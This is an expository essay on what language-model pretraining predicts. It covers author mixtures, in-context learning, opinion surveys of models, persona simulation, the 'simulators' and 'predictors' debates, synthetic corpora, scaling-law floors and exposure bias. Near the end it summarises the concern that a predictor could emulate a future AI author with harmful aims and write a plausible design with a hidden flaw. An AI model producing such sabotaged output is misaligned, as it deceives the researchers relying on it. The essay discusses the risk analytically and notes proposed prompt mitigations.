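The researchers then trained real networks on 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. They used transformers, the design behind most current language models, and LSTMs, an older design. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. Extra examples made no difference in networks trained on only one concept. Prompts built from concepts absent from the training data also failed, as this view predicts, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a weight that starts at zero.

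The trained networks also differed from the ideal. On one version of the data, a 16-layer transformer had a slightly lower loss than an LSTM (1.33 against 1.35) but answered fewer prompts correctly (85% against 96%). Loss on ordinary documents was again a poor guide to behaviour on unusual prompts. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. Order would not matter to a learner that treated the examples as separate pieces of evidence, because it would multiply the same factors each time. Different orders create different joins between examples, which may explain part of the change in accuracy.

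Larger models have a similar problem. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes work from the same year that tested language models on data whose order carries no information. For such data, a Bayesian learner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after one more observation. The models' predictions did not meet this condition, and the researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The result is good evidence that models do not treat examples as unordered draws from one fixed task, but weaker evidence against the view that they copy a mixture of human authors, because people care about order even where they shouldn't. For example, someone inventing a list of coin flips may well feel that a tail is due after writing three heads.

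### Sources that never mix

In both Andreas's encyclopedia and Xie and colleagues' data, each document comes from a single source. Mathematicians call such a process non-ergodic, meaning that even a very long sample from one source never comes to resemble the whole collection. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that any model that minimises the log loss on such data must adapt to its context, whatever its architecture. They also calculated how fast an ideal model would adapt and compared the results with trained networks.

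The test case was a bag of coins with different biases. For each training sequence, a program drew one coin from the bag and recorded its flips, so the coin corresponds to the author. Suppose the bag holds three coins, which come up heads with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and the program has drawn the fair one. Before any flips, the ideal prediction is 50–50, with an expected loss of 1 bit. If the first flip is heads, the coin biased towards heads becomes the most likely, the predicted probability of heads rises to 0.58, and the expected loss on the next flip of the fair coin rises to 1.02 bits. The fair coin becomes the most likely only after more flips, and the loss then falls back. The trained transformers closely followed the calculated curves, including the early rise in loss.

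With a great many different coins in the bag, the model's excess loss from not knowing the coin is about $1/(2\ell)$ nats after $\ell$ flips (a nat is 1.44 bits). This is about 0.05 nats after 10 flips and 0.005 after 100, and it halves each time the context doubles in length.

Some clues in text narrow down the source faster. Riechers and colleagues built a toy corpus in which every document mentioned either Mr. Dursley, from the Harry Potter books, or Mr. Wonka, from *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, but never both, so one mention ruled out the other source. In real text, they expect a hierarchy of ambiguity, from language through genre and author to attitude, in which some candidates are ruled out at once and others gradually become less likely. With coins, no candidate is ever ruled out completely, because any of the coins could produce any series of flips.

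The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports a later bound on a model's error that grows with $\log(N)/\tau$, where $N$ is the number of sources in the mixture and $\tau$ is the length of the context. The number of sources therefore has little effect on the bound, as in the bound for identifying chess players.

How well a model continues a dentist's blog from a short opening depends on who else wrote the corpus, because other authors could have written the same opening. Similarly, for a model trained on flips of coins from a bag, the average loss on a fair coin is exactly 1 bit per flip if every coin in the bag is fair, and higher if some are biased.

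### When the text reveals the population

Suppose every document in a corpus is a single word, which is "yes" in half of the documents and "no" in the other half. Half the authors might always write "yes" and the other half always "no", or every author might pick between the two words at random with equal probability. Either population could have written the same corpus, so in both cases the ideal model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5.

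The populations differ only in what their authors would write next. After "yes yes yes", a member of the divided population is certain to write "yes" again, while a coin-flipper does so with probability 0.5. Log loss on a corpus of four-word documents would distinguish the two populations, because the divided population writes "yes yes yes yes" half the time and the coin-flippers only one time in 16. If the corpus has only one-word documents, the loss doesn't measure the model's predictions in longer ones, so what a trained model does after "yes yes yes" depends on its inductive bias.

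Longer documents reveal more about the population of authors. Suppose each author $a$ writes "yes" with a fixed probability $p_a$ at every word. One-word documents show only the average of $p_a$ over the population. Two-word documents also show the average of $p_a^2$, which is how often "yes yes" occurs, and each further word adds the average of the next power. Many different populations share the same first few averages, so a corpus of short documents leaves much about its authors undetermined.

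A person who posts 500 comments on a website leaves a long record, as the chess players did. But if the corpus stores each comment as a separate document without the username, it doesn't record that one person wrote them all, and training never rewards a model for identifying the consistency between them.

The text also cannot show which passages come from the same person. Two people with the same policy count as one author in the formula, and someone who writes differently at work and to friends may count as two. A model can learn to separate only the styles, beliefs and purposes that affect the next token. This helps explain why the hidden variable is an agent for Andreas, a type of document for Xie and colleagues, and a coin for Riechers and colleagues.

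### Whose population it is

The weights in the mixture count text, not people. An author's weight is proportional to the number of tokens the author wrote, times the fraction that survived the developers' filters, times the number of passes that training made over what was left:

$$w_a \propto n_a \times k_a \times r_a$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a million people each write 100 tokens of comments and 1,000 professionals each write 100,000 tokens of articles, so that each group writes 100 million tokens. If a quality filter keeps 20% of the comments and 80% of the articles, and the developers include the articles three times, the model trains on 20 million tokens of comments and 240 million tokens of articles. The professionals are one in a thousand of these writers but supply 92% of the training tokens, and people who publish nothing supply none.

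Developers make choices of this kind, as the K2 team did, but few publish the mix outsiders would need to work out the weights.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that, because so many people wrote the text, it is a mistake to think of a large model as an intelligent agent. They compare it to a market price or a government statistic, which condenses the knowledge of many people and loses some of it. In their example, someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers. Shalizi (2025), one of the four co-authors, calls a technology cultural if it changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, as writing and printing did. He considers language models a new form of information retrieval more than a kind of mind.

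Andreas agrees that a model as a whole is not an agent with beliefs of its own. But he holds that within one document it can represent an author's beliefs and goals well enough to act on them, which a library catalogue cannot do. His view and the catalogue view differ more over what to call a program that can continue anybody's text than over what pretraining matches. The catalogue comparison also fits pretraining better than later reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour because it succeeds, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

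The comparison with statistics leads to the testable expectation that a model trained to be accurate on average will be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare ones, as Farrell and colleagues point out. *AI as social technology*, a follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that this trade-off disadvantages small groups and people less well represented in the corpus, and that a model may give no sign when its training data covers a situation poorly.

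Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure whose views models' answers reflect, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys to nine models, recorded the probability each model gave each answer, and compared the results with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it. Their score is 1 when two distributions of answers are the same and falls the further apart they are on the scale of options. On a four-point scale from "a great deal" to "not at all", a model that always picks the second option when everyone in the group picks the first scores 0.67, and one that always picks the last scores 0. The table gives the scores for three OpenAI models of the time.

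| Political group | ada (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned on human feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 |

All four base models in the study were closest to moderates, though their distances from the different groups varied little. The feedback-tuned text-davinci-003 was further from every group and closest to liberals, and it put approval of President Biden above 99%. On most topics, the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Every model was a poor match for the views of people over 65, Mormons and widowed people. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group usually moved it modestly towards that group.

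These models are long obsolete, and they could differ from the US public and still match the corpus, because older and widowed people may have written less of it. A survey form is also not typical web text. The tokens that follow a survey question in a corpus may come from a textbook or a test answer key, so even a perfect model of all the authors would not necessarily answer like a sample of the public.

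### Persona mixture models

A fairer test compares a model with what people wrote next in the same situation. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, did this for conversations. Developers often use a language model to play the human user when they test a chatbot, and they usually pick a post-trained assistant and give it a description of the person to play. Kang and colleagues argue that a base model suits the part better. They write its target as a mixture over $z$, the speaker's hidden state, including emotions, beliefs and goals:

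$$p^*(u \mid c) = \int p^*(u \mid c, z)\, p^*(z \mid c)\, dz$$

where $c$ is the conversation so far and $u$ is the next thing the speaker says. Because $z$ depends on the whole conversation, the formula can be applied afresh at each turn, which suits dialogue better than a single author drawn at the start.

The researchers used seven open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters, each in a base and a post-trained version. They drew 306 to 1,024 contexts from each of five English-language collections: Reddit threads, two sets of chats between people and AI systems, and two sets of task-oriented dialogues between people. Each model generated eight versions of the next human turn for every context.

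On Reddit and the two sets of AI chats, a score called MAUVE was used to compare the generated turns as a group with the human turns as a group. A score of 1 means the two groups are statistically indistinguishable. The larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, and their post-trained counterparts scored well below that. These scores support the claim that base models cover the range of things people say. They are weaker evidence that each reply suited its speaker, because MAUVE pools replies from many conversations.

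Kang and colleagues also tested whether models predicted human replies about as well as their own replies. Base models predicted both almost equally well, while post-trained models predicted their own text very well and human text much less well. A model that matched the human distribution would predict both equally well, but so would one that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The results are therefore stronger evidence that post-trained models don't match the human distribution than that base models do.

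A travel-planning dialogue shows how an assistant differs from a person. Whoever played the user had a private list of ten wishes, including outdoor seating, and the other speaker opened by asking how they were. The person and the base model each replied that they were doing well. The post-trained model replied that it was good and asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across models, post-trained versions expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per turn, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people.

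The results were less clear for the order of conversational moves, such as requesting, informing and thanking. The researchers measured how much the frequencies of three-move sequences differed from those of human users, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.330 | 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.325 | 0.321 |
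| Qwen3-14B | 0.331 | 0.389 |

The base version was closer in two of the three pairs, but only Qwen3 showed a large difference, and none of the base models came near zero. A combined system did better, at 0.280. Its base model proposed several replies, and a post-trained model picked one without changing it. This suggests the base models produced a fair number of replies that did not fit the conversation.

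The mixture explains why a simulated person's details can change between runs. If a prompt describes only a 40-year-old nurse, one run may give her three children and another none. Kang and colleagues argue that this is not an error, since a few traits describe many people and each run produces a different one. Anyone who wants the same nurse throughout has to keep her earlier answers in the context.

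Kang and colleagues report, without giving figures, that base models reproduce many typical human mistakes and false beliefs, but usually less often than people do, and that the models struggle to "unknow" things when playing someone with little education. If this holds up, it is evidence against the simplest mixture, in which a model continuing text clearly written by a layperson would make errors as often as a layperson. It could also mean that people who write about a subject know more than people who don't. The model would then be matching its authors correctly, but those authors would not be representative of people in general. Kang and colleagues leave open which groups of people pretraining over-represents.

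### Whether an average of authors is anyone's view

A model that copies a population of authors averages the probabilities of what they would write, not the content. If half the authors in a corpus think that a bridge opened in 1890 and half think 1910, the ideal model writes "1890" half the time and "1910" half the time, and does not write "1900". Critics of the population reading object that a model averaging over millions of people should express a bland compromise that none of them holds, but this objection would apply if the model averaged content.

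Whole documents, like single answers, each come from one author's distribution rather than a blend. At temperature 1, sampling from the mixture one token at a time produces the same documents, with the same frequencies, as picking an author at random and letting that author write the whole document. Both procedures give a document $x$ the probability $\sum_a w_a \pi_a(x)$. They differ in when the author is chosen. Andreas notes that a model starts uncommitted to any set of beliefs, and that each sampled token adds information about the speaker. If the model happens to sample the words "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient", the ideal continuation depends on what else people who think rutabagas are sentient believe, however few of them there may be. The persona selection model, an account of AI assistants, builds on this by treating post-training as a way to favour one of the characters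 that a base model can already play.

Real models sometimes write things that no single author would. Andreas quotes a 2022 version of GPT-3 that continued the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" by saying that the mother always made it for the narrator as a child. He generated this text by always choosing the most likely token, so the guarantee for sampling at temperature 1 does not apply. The model was also imperfect, and its continuation contradicted what the narrator had just claimed.

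The objection is stronger for rare authors. Suppose a community writes one in every 10,000 tokens of the corpus, and a model predicts its members as though they were typical authors, which adds one bit per token to the loss on their text. The average loss over the corpus rises by only 0.0001 bits per token. A model with limited capacity reduces its average loss more by improving slightly on common kinds of text, so it may continue a rare author's work in a more ordinary voice than the author's own.

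The model's probabilities can also be misread. Before the context gives any hint of the author, a model trained on the divided population gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, although every author in that population is certain. Someone who took this number as the model's opinion would conclude that the model is undecided. The number is closer to a poll result, and it depends on which authors wrote the training data.

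## The view that the model predicts the process behind the text

A weather station's log might read "06:00 11.2 °C, 07:00 11.9 °C, 08:00 13.1 °C, 09:00". To continue it well, a model has to assign high probability to temperatures a little above 13 °C. How fast a morning warms up and how many decimal places the sensor reports are much more useful for this prediction than who installed the station.

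People who hold the process view think that all text is like this to some degree. On their account, the model's target is everything that caused the text to be as it is, and authors are only one of the causes. Let $s$ be a full description of the circumstances behind a text, including its author, the events it reports and whatever happened to it afterwards. The ideal prediction is then

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_s P(s \mid x_{<t})\; P(x_t \mid s, x_{<t})$$

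This is the formula for a mixture of authors, except that the hidden variable $s$ includes more than who is writing. If nothing else in $s$ matters, the two formulas are the same.

### Causes other than authors

A sports reporter chooses the words of a match report but not the score, so a model that has learned which team is stronger will predict the score better than one that has learned only the reporter's style. The bottom row of a financial table is usually the sum of the rows above it, so a model can predict it by adding them. Software generates server logs, timestamps and the comment count above a thread.

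Other people and programs then alter what the author wrote. Editors shorten it and moderators delete some of it. Crawlers, the programs that download web pages, may save a page with its menus but without its second half. Developers' filters throw out documents that look repetitive or badly written.

Selection of this kind can make a corpus misrepresent even a single author. Suppose a man insults the other person in 30% of his replies on a forum, and the moderators delete 90% of the insulting replies and none of the others. Out of every 100 replies he writes, 3 insulting and 70 polite ones survive, so 3/73, or about 4%, of his replies in the corpus are insulting. The ideal model matches this 4% rate, which results from the man's and the moderators' behavior together and isn't the policy of either.

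### Simulators and simulacra

The best-known statement of the process view is the essay "Simulators" by the pseudonymous writer Janus. The blogger Scott Alexander, who summarised it in *Janus' Simulators*, dates it to September 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. In the preceding decade, writers on AI safety had mostly discussed agents that pursue a goal, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. Janus argued that GPT, meaning OpenAI's models of that name and any similar ones, was none of these.

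With unlimited text, a model could minimise its loss by counting how often each continuation followed each context. Real corpora are too small for this because almost every long context occurs only once, but a compact rule that captures the regularities in text can replace the counts. Janus compares this rule to the laws of physics, which people worked out from events they had observed and can now apply to arrangements of matter that nobody has seen. Similarly, a model that has learned how text develops can continue a scene that no author has written.

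Janus concludes that the most a model could learn from a dataset is "the conditional structure of the universe" implied by all its demonstrations together, rather than just the behaviour of the best demonstrator. Conditional structure means what tends to follow from what. A corpus might contain many accounts of what frost does to tomatoes and many records of the weather in Oslo, but nothing about tomatoes in Oslo. A model that had learned both regularities could still continue a letter from someone growing tomatoes there. Janus accepts the term "behaviour cloning" for pretraining, provided that it refers to cloning a universe rather than a single demonstrator.

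The essay also distinguishes the model, which it calls a simulator, from the characters and situations the model produces, which it calls simulacra. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student rather than to the laws of physics, and another student governed by the same laws may pass. Similarly, on this view, a wrong answer from the model shows what the character set up by the prompt could do, and a different prompt might produce a character who does better. The model can also write a scheming villain's lines without having the villain's goals, and it will just as readily write the scene in which the villain's plan fails.

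Janus uses the same distinction to argue against the idea that a model wants to predict text accurately. An agent that wanted this should try to make its text easier to predict, for example by steering every story towards repetition. But during pretraining the model's own output never becomes part of a later context, so training never rewards it for influencing what comes next. This reasoning is sound for pretraining but not for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the consequences of what it writes.

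The evidence does not fully support the comparison with physics. Janus concedes that several different "laws" could predict the training text equally well but give different predictions for other text. Reizinger and colleagues' models differed in this way on strings that broke the rules of their training data. Most contexts also leave out much of what determined the continuation.

The essay *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) develops these doubts in a direct reply to Janus. It argues that better prediction only brings a model closer to the distribution of crawled web pages. Suppose a model had worked out how to solve the alignment problem, that is, how to get AI systems to do what their makers intend. Given the prompt "The solution to alignment is:", it should still not write down the solution, because web pages that begin this way don't contain one. Setting the scene in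 2050 with an alignment textbook doesn't help much, because on today's internet such an opening most likely comes from a discussion of prompting or an eccentric forum. The essay also suggests that a half-trained model might generalise beyond its data and then lose that ability as its fit improved, like a child who says "goed" before learning the exceptions.

The essay's other objection is that many accounts of what goes on in writers' minds are consistent with what they wrote. Even a perfect Bayesian reasoner with the whole corpus might therefore remain unsure which is right. Scientists deal with this problem by doing experiments, which a model cannot do during pretraining.

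These are strong objections to the hope that a model with a low enough loss would know everything. But they do not show that the model is trained to match a human author, because the distribution of web pages still depends on match scores, morning temperatures and moderators.

### Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a writer on AI risk, disputes the common argument that a model trained on human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. He asks what it would take to predict all the text on the internet. His clearest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes.

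Whoever wrote the line "8633, 89, 97" could have picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model reading from left to right sees 8633 first and has to predict 89. The obvious method is to divide 8633 by each prime in turn, and 89 is the 24th prime. Once 89 appears, a single division gives 97. A model that had learned only that the next number is a two-digit prime, and assigned equal probability to all 21, would have a loss of 4.4 bits on the first factor. If the smaller prime always comes first, a model that could factorise 8633 would have a loss of zero.

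A laptop can multiply two primes hundreds of digits long in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from their product. Yudkowsky does not expect GPT models to do this. He uses the example to show that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than whatever produced the text.

The difficulty comes from the order of the tokens, because the reader sees the product before the primes that the author started with. Tom Shlomi, commenting on the post, explained that a predictor given every step of a computation in its original order need not be more capable than the process that carried it out, but that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. A newspaper, for example, puts the verdict in the headline and the evidence further down, so a model has to work backwards from the verdict to predict the evidence well.

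Yudkowsky also gives less mathematical examples. Scientists write the results section of a paper after doing the experiment, while a model has to predict the results beforehand. An author may spend hours on a verse that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. People make mistakes in conversation without effort, but someone else would have to know them very well to predict which mistakes they will make. An actor who knows a character that well and plays the part perfectly is less error-prone than the character.

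The post ends by saying that GPTs are "not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors". Janus replied that a predictor becomes a simulator when it runs in a sampling loop. This seems right, and it resolves most of the dispute over the word "simulator". The network predicts, and sampling from it produces the characters and scenes that Janus had in mind.

### What a hard task shows about a model

Besides denying a ceiling, Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that a GPT's task is harder than being an actual human, which he called a "naked mathematical truth". He inferred that it would be surprising if such models ended up thinking as humans do. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the comparison is confused.

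Kulveit pointed out that human brains also work to predict their sensory input, and that the difficulty of doing this perfectly has no upper limit either. His example is a friend who analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper that reported the Higgs boson. The friend's brain had to predict the outcomes of enormous numbers of particle collisions as they appeared through detectors and computers. Yudkowsky had compared perfect performance at predicting text with people's ordinary performance at their own task. Perfectly predicting text and perfectly predicting what a retina will register are both impossibly hard. At the levels they have actually reached, a person and GPT-4 would each fail at the other's task.

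Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to rebut people who argue that a model trained to imitate human text will never need abilities that humans lack. Kulveit agreed that they are wrong but maintained that the argument in the post didn't properly establish this. A later reviewer, in the discussion below *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, also accepts that being human is not enough to predict text perfectly. The reviewer doesn't think this supports the stronger claim that predicting text is harder than being human, since more intelligent people are better at being human too.

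Kulveit is right to reject the inference that models think in unhuman ways. The difficulty of perfect prediction doesn't show how a model makes imperfect predictions, and all real models are imperfect. He adds that the human "loss function" makes some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, from which we learn very little about those people.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption. A program that wins a third of its games has not learned to do that, so the difficulty of perfect play is no reason to be impressed by it. Similarly, a network might learn only the format of the list of primes, leave the 4.4 bits of loss unchanged, and improve its predictions of something easier.

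Kulveit uses the term "cognitive economy" for the idea that a network with limited capacity will improve where it can reduce the loss most easily. It can't learn to predict random human errors, but many human errors are systematic, and the easiest way to predict those is often to go through the same steps as the person who makes them. This is a reason to expect some human-like processing even if the target is the whole process behind the text.

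Christiano turned the disagreement into a testable question. A model's most useful reasoning might happen internally as it works out what a person would say, or it might be in the human reasoning steps that the model predicts. One test is to ask a model directly for the outcome of a news story, and then ask it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability must come from copying useful human steps. Christiano thought in 2023 that each method was better in some ways, and that copying the steps was more useful for most economically valuable work. He expected the copying to stop mattering in the limit of very strong predictors, but expected AI to transform the world well before then.

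### Levels of description

Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that the many people who still dismiss language models as "just" next-token predictors are confusing the process that shaped a system with what the system does. He draws on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. The table shows his comparison.

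| Level | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | Companies, which seek profit |
| Main way of learning | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| What the learning produces | A model of the world, and methods such as carrying the one | Probably a model of the world, and similar methods |
| How the hardware represents it | Patterns of neural activity, such as ring-like surfaces for location | Patterns of network activity, such as helices for position in a line |

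Alexander thinks it is a mistake to picture a model answering a sum by recalling which syllables often occur together. He compares the model to a person doing a sum, who is not thinking about reproduction, even though evolution shaped the person's brain, and is not aware of predicting a sensation.

The entry about helices comes from research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line will break in a page of text. The researchers found that Claude uses positions on helices in a six-dimensional space to represent quantities such as the number of characters so far, and compares these quantities by rotating the helices. This illustrates the process view in particular, because the page layout determines where lines break in text of a fixed width. Claude has therefore learned to track something that has little to do with what the author believed or wanted.

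Alexander's argument works well against the word "just", because a simple objective can produce a complicated mechanism. It gives less support to any particular account of that mechanism. He says only that a language model "probably" contains a model of the world like a person's, and the comparison leaves out an important difference. A child can push a cup off a table to see what happens, but a model in pretraining gets only text that people and machines have already produced.

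### When machines write the corpus

The same review of Yudkowsky's post says that what a model could do if trained only to predict human text had become an academic question by 2024, because developers were also using synthetic data and other kinds of training. Developers' reports from 2026 show that this practice has since grown.

Arcee's Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens, sampled from a mix of 20 trillion. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the project. About 6.5 trillion of these were web text rephrased by a model, 1 trillion were multilingual text, and 800 billion were code. If all of them went into the mix, about 40% of it was synthetic. The *K2-Horizon* corpus contains more synthetic text.

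In training data for code, machine-generated text often supplements human-written code. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens that includes raw code from public repositories. The developers added summaries of that code, translations between programming languages, tests and task descriptions, as well as synthetic questions and answers, code reviews and explanations.

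SYNTH is an extreme case, a pretraining corpus that uses human-written text only as source material. According to *It's All Training* (2026), its developers built it from 50,000 Wikipedia articles to replace the usual sequence of training stages with a single one. They compared two 600-million-parameter models with the same design, one pretrained on web data and the other on SYNTH. The web-data model gave no valid answers until it had been through post-training, and even then it trailed the SYNTH model by a double-digit margin. A corpus can therefore contain much of what developers normally leave to post-training, and a model trained only to predict the next token may behave more like an assistant than like a member of the public.

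Rephrased text has a simple description. If a person writes the text $x$ with probability $H(x)$, and a rewriting model turns it into $y$ with probability $r(y \mid x)$, then the corpus contains $y$ with probability

$$P(y) = \sum_x H(x)\, r(y \mid x)$$

The person still supplies most of the facts and opinions, while the rewriting model supplies the wording. If 40% of people misspell a word and the rewriting model corrects it every time, the new model's target contains no misspellings of that word. If the rewriting model sometimes adds false details that no person believed, the target contains those too.

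When a language model has rewritten the text in a corpus, the training target is no longer strictly human behaviour, although most of the content still comes originally from people. The process view needs no adjustment, because the rewriting model is one more cause of the text. The weakness of a view that includes every possible cause is that no corpus could count against it. It has to be tested by its predictions about models, such as whether they learn to use arithmetic, page layouts and the weather to predict text.

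Machine-written text also gets into training corpora without anyone planning it. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* gives the hypothetical example of a model that finds a good way to explain a formula. Many people learn the explanation from conversations with the model and repeat it in papers and blogs. When developers train the next model on those papers and blogs, they reinforce whatever computation produced the explanation. A model may change the distribution that its successors have to match, even if each one learns only by prediction. Janus's argument that pretraining gives a model no reason to influence its input still holds within one training run, but over several runs, later models will learn the explanations that spread.

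### Predicting text by future AI systems

A model that predicts the whole process behind a text should also allow for changes in who or what writes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) draws a worrying consequence from this for people who might use a very good predictor to do research. They could give it the opening of a paper that solves some hard problem and let it predict the rest. But if the paper would have to be better than anything a human could write, its most likely author is an AI system.

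Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose that AI systems write 10% of the papers in some future year, that one in a thousand of their papers is as good as the prompt implies, and that only one in a million human papers is. The weights are then

AI: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001

human: 0.9 × 0.000001 = 0.0000009

so the probability of an AI author is about 99%. If the imagined AI system has harmful aims, an accurate prediction of its paper could include whatever that system would write to further them, such as a plausible design with a hidden flaw. The predictor itself needs no harmful aims for this to happen. Hubinger and colleagues suggested prompts that make a human author more likely, for instance by dating the paper to a time before powerful AI, and asking for no more ability than people could plausibly have.

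The concern assumes that a model treats a prompt as evidence about a document that might come to exist. A model that closely matched today's web would be more likely to treat a paper from the future as fiction or a prompting experiment, as *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* argued about the 2050 textbook. It is an open question which a strong model would do. A milder version of the problem arises without this assumption. Because some corpora contain trillions of machine-written tokens, a good predictor will often do better if it recognises a context as machine-written and continues it as that machine would, including the machine's typical mistakes.

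### The loss that no model can remove

A model's expected log loss is the entropy of the process behind the text plus the model's divergence from that process. Subtracting an estimate of the entropy from the loss would therefore show roughly how far the model still is from the process. Scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the losses of many models of different sizes, seem to offer such an estimate.

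The most influential one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who described it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, they fitted

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The last two terms shrink towards zero as the model and its training data grow, leaving the constant $E$, the irreducible loss. The researchers interpreted $E$ as the entropy of natural text and estimated it at 1.69 nats per token, or about 2.4 bits. For their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the other two terms add up to 0.25 nats.

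Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered the data from one of the paper's charts and repeated the fit. They obtained 1.82 for $E$, and with their values the other two terms for Chinchilla add up to 0.16 nats. This reduced the estimated distance to the floor by about a third, although the model had not changed. Nobody has observed the floor, and estimates of it depend on how one extends a curve far beyond the measurements.

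These values also depend on the kind of text, how it is divided into tokens, and the length of the context. *It's All Training* notes that the Chinchilla coefficients came from web text, so they may not apply to a corpus like SYNTH. The upper bound that Scheibner and colleagues measured more recently kept falling as the context grew.

Even if the fit were perfect, $E$ could be higher than the entropy of the source, because it can include loss on text that is hard to predict but not random. In the list of large primes, the product fully determines the factors, so their entropy given the product is zero. But if no model in the experiment can factorise large numbers, the loss on the factors will stay the same as the models grow, and the fit will include it in $E$. $E$ is therefore the loss that would remain for endlessly larger models of the same kind if the trend continued.

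Even a loss exactly equal to the entropy would not identify the process behind the text, because different processes can produce the same text. In the corpus, the man on the moderated forum appears to be insulting in 4% of his replies. A milder man on an unmoderated forum, who really is insulting 4% of the time, could leave exactly the same text. We could not tell from the loss which of the two the model had learned about.

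## Do small errors build up as the model writes?

A language model is trained to continue existing text, but in use it has to continue its own, so an early mistake can lead to others. Researchers call the damage from this difference exposure bias. How serious it is depends partly on how closely the model can match its target.

### Losses that grow with the square of the length

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how badly small errors could build up for a cloned policy, such as a network that has learned to steer from a human driver. Suppose the network disagrees with the driver at one step in 1,000, measured on stretches where the driver is in control. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it spends an average of 4.9 steps of a 100-step drive off course, and 18.8 steps of a 200-step drive. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of steps off course, because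 a longer drive has more opportunities for a first mistake and more steps left after it.

Foster and colleagues give the general bound. Let $J$ be a policy's average total reward, $R$ the largest total reward possible, $H$ the horizon, and $L$ the rate of disagreement in states that the demonstrator visits. Up to a constant factor,

$$J(\text{demonstrator}) - J(\text{learner}) \lesssim R \cdot H \cdot L$$

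If each step can earn one point, then $R = H$ and the possible loss grows with $H^2$. Ross and Bagnell found a three-state example in which the loss is this large, so no better bound holds in general if we know only $L$ about the learner.

In 2011, Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner acts, the demonstrator labels each state the learner reaches with the action the demonstrator would have taken there, and the learner trains on these labels before trying again. A driver who never leaves the middle of the road can therefore still teach the network how to return to it. With DAgger, the bound contains $\mu H$ instead of $H^2$, where $\mu$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide road $\mu$ is small, and the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. But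 one wrong action at a cliff edge can ruin the rest of the drive, so $\mu$ can be as large as $H$, and DAgger's bound is no better than the original.

The people who wrote the text in a web corpus are not available for this, but developers can do something similar when the demonstrator is another language model, because that model can give its probabilities for the next token after any text.

### LeCun's formula

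The best-known version of the worry for language models comes from a 2023 talk by the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives his formula. If each token has a probability $e$ of being an error, the probability that a text of $n$ tokens is correct is

$$(1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$, this is about 0.37 for 100 tokens and 0.00004 for 1,000. Under this formula, errors at a constant rate are enough to ruin a long text, even if no error causes another.

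The argument that small errors build up assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. *Beyond Exponential Decay* points out that a transformer uses its earlier output to predict each new token, so its errors are not independent, and cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall partway through a text. The article also separates tokens by how much later text depends on them. Suppose that only one token in 20 involves a decision that could spoil the answer, and that the others just finish words or phrases. A text of 1,000 tokens then contains 50 such decisions. If each has a 1% error rate, the text is correct with probability $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$.

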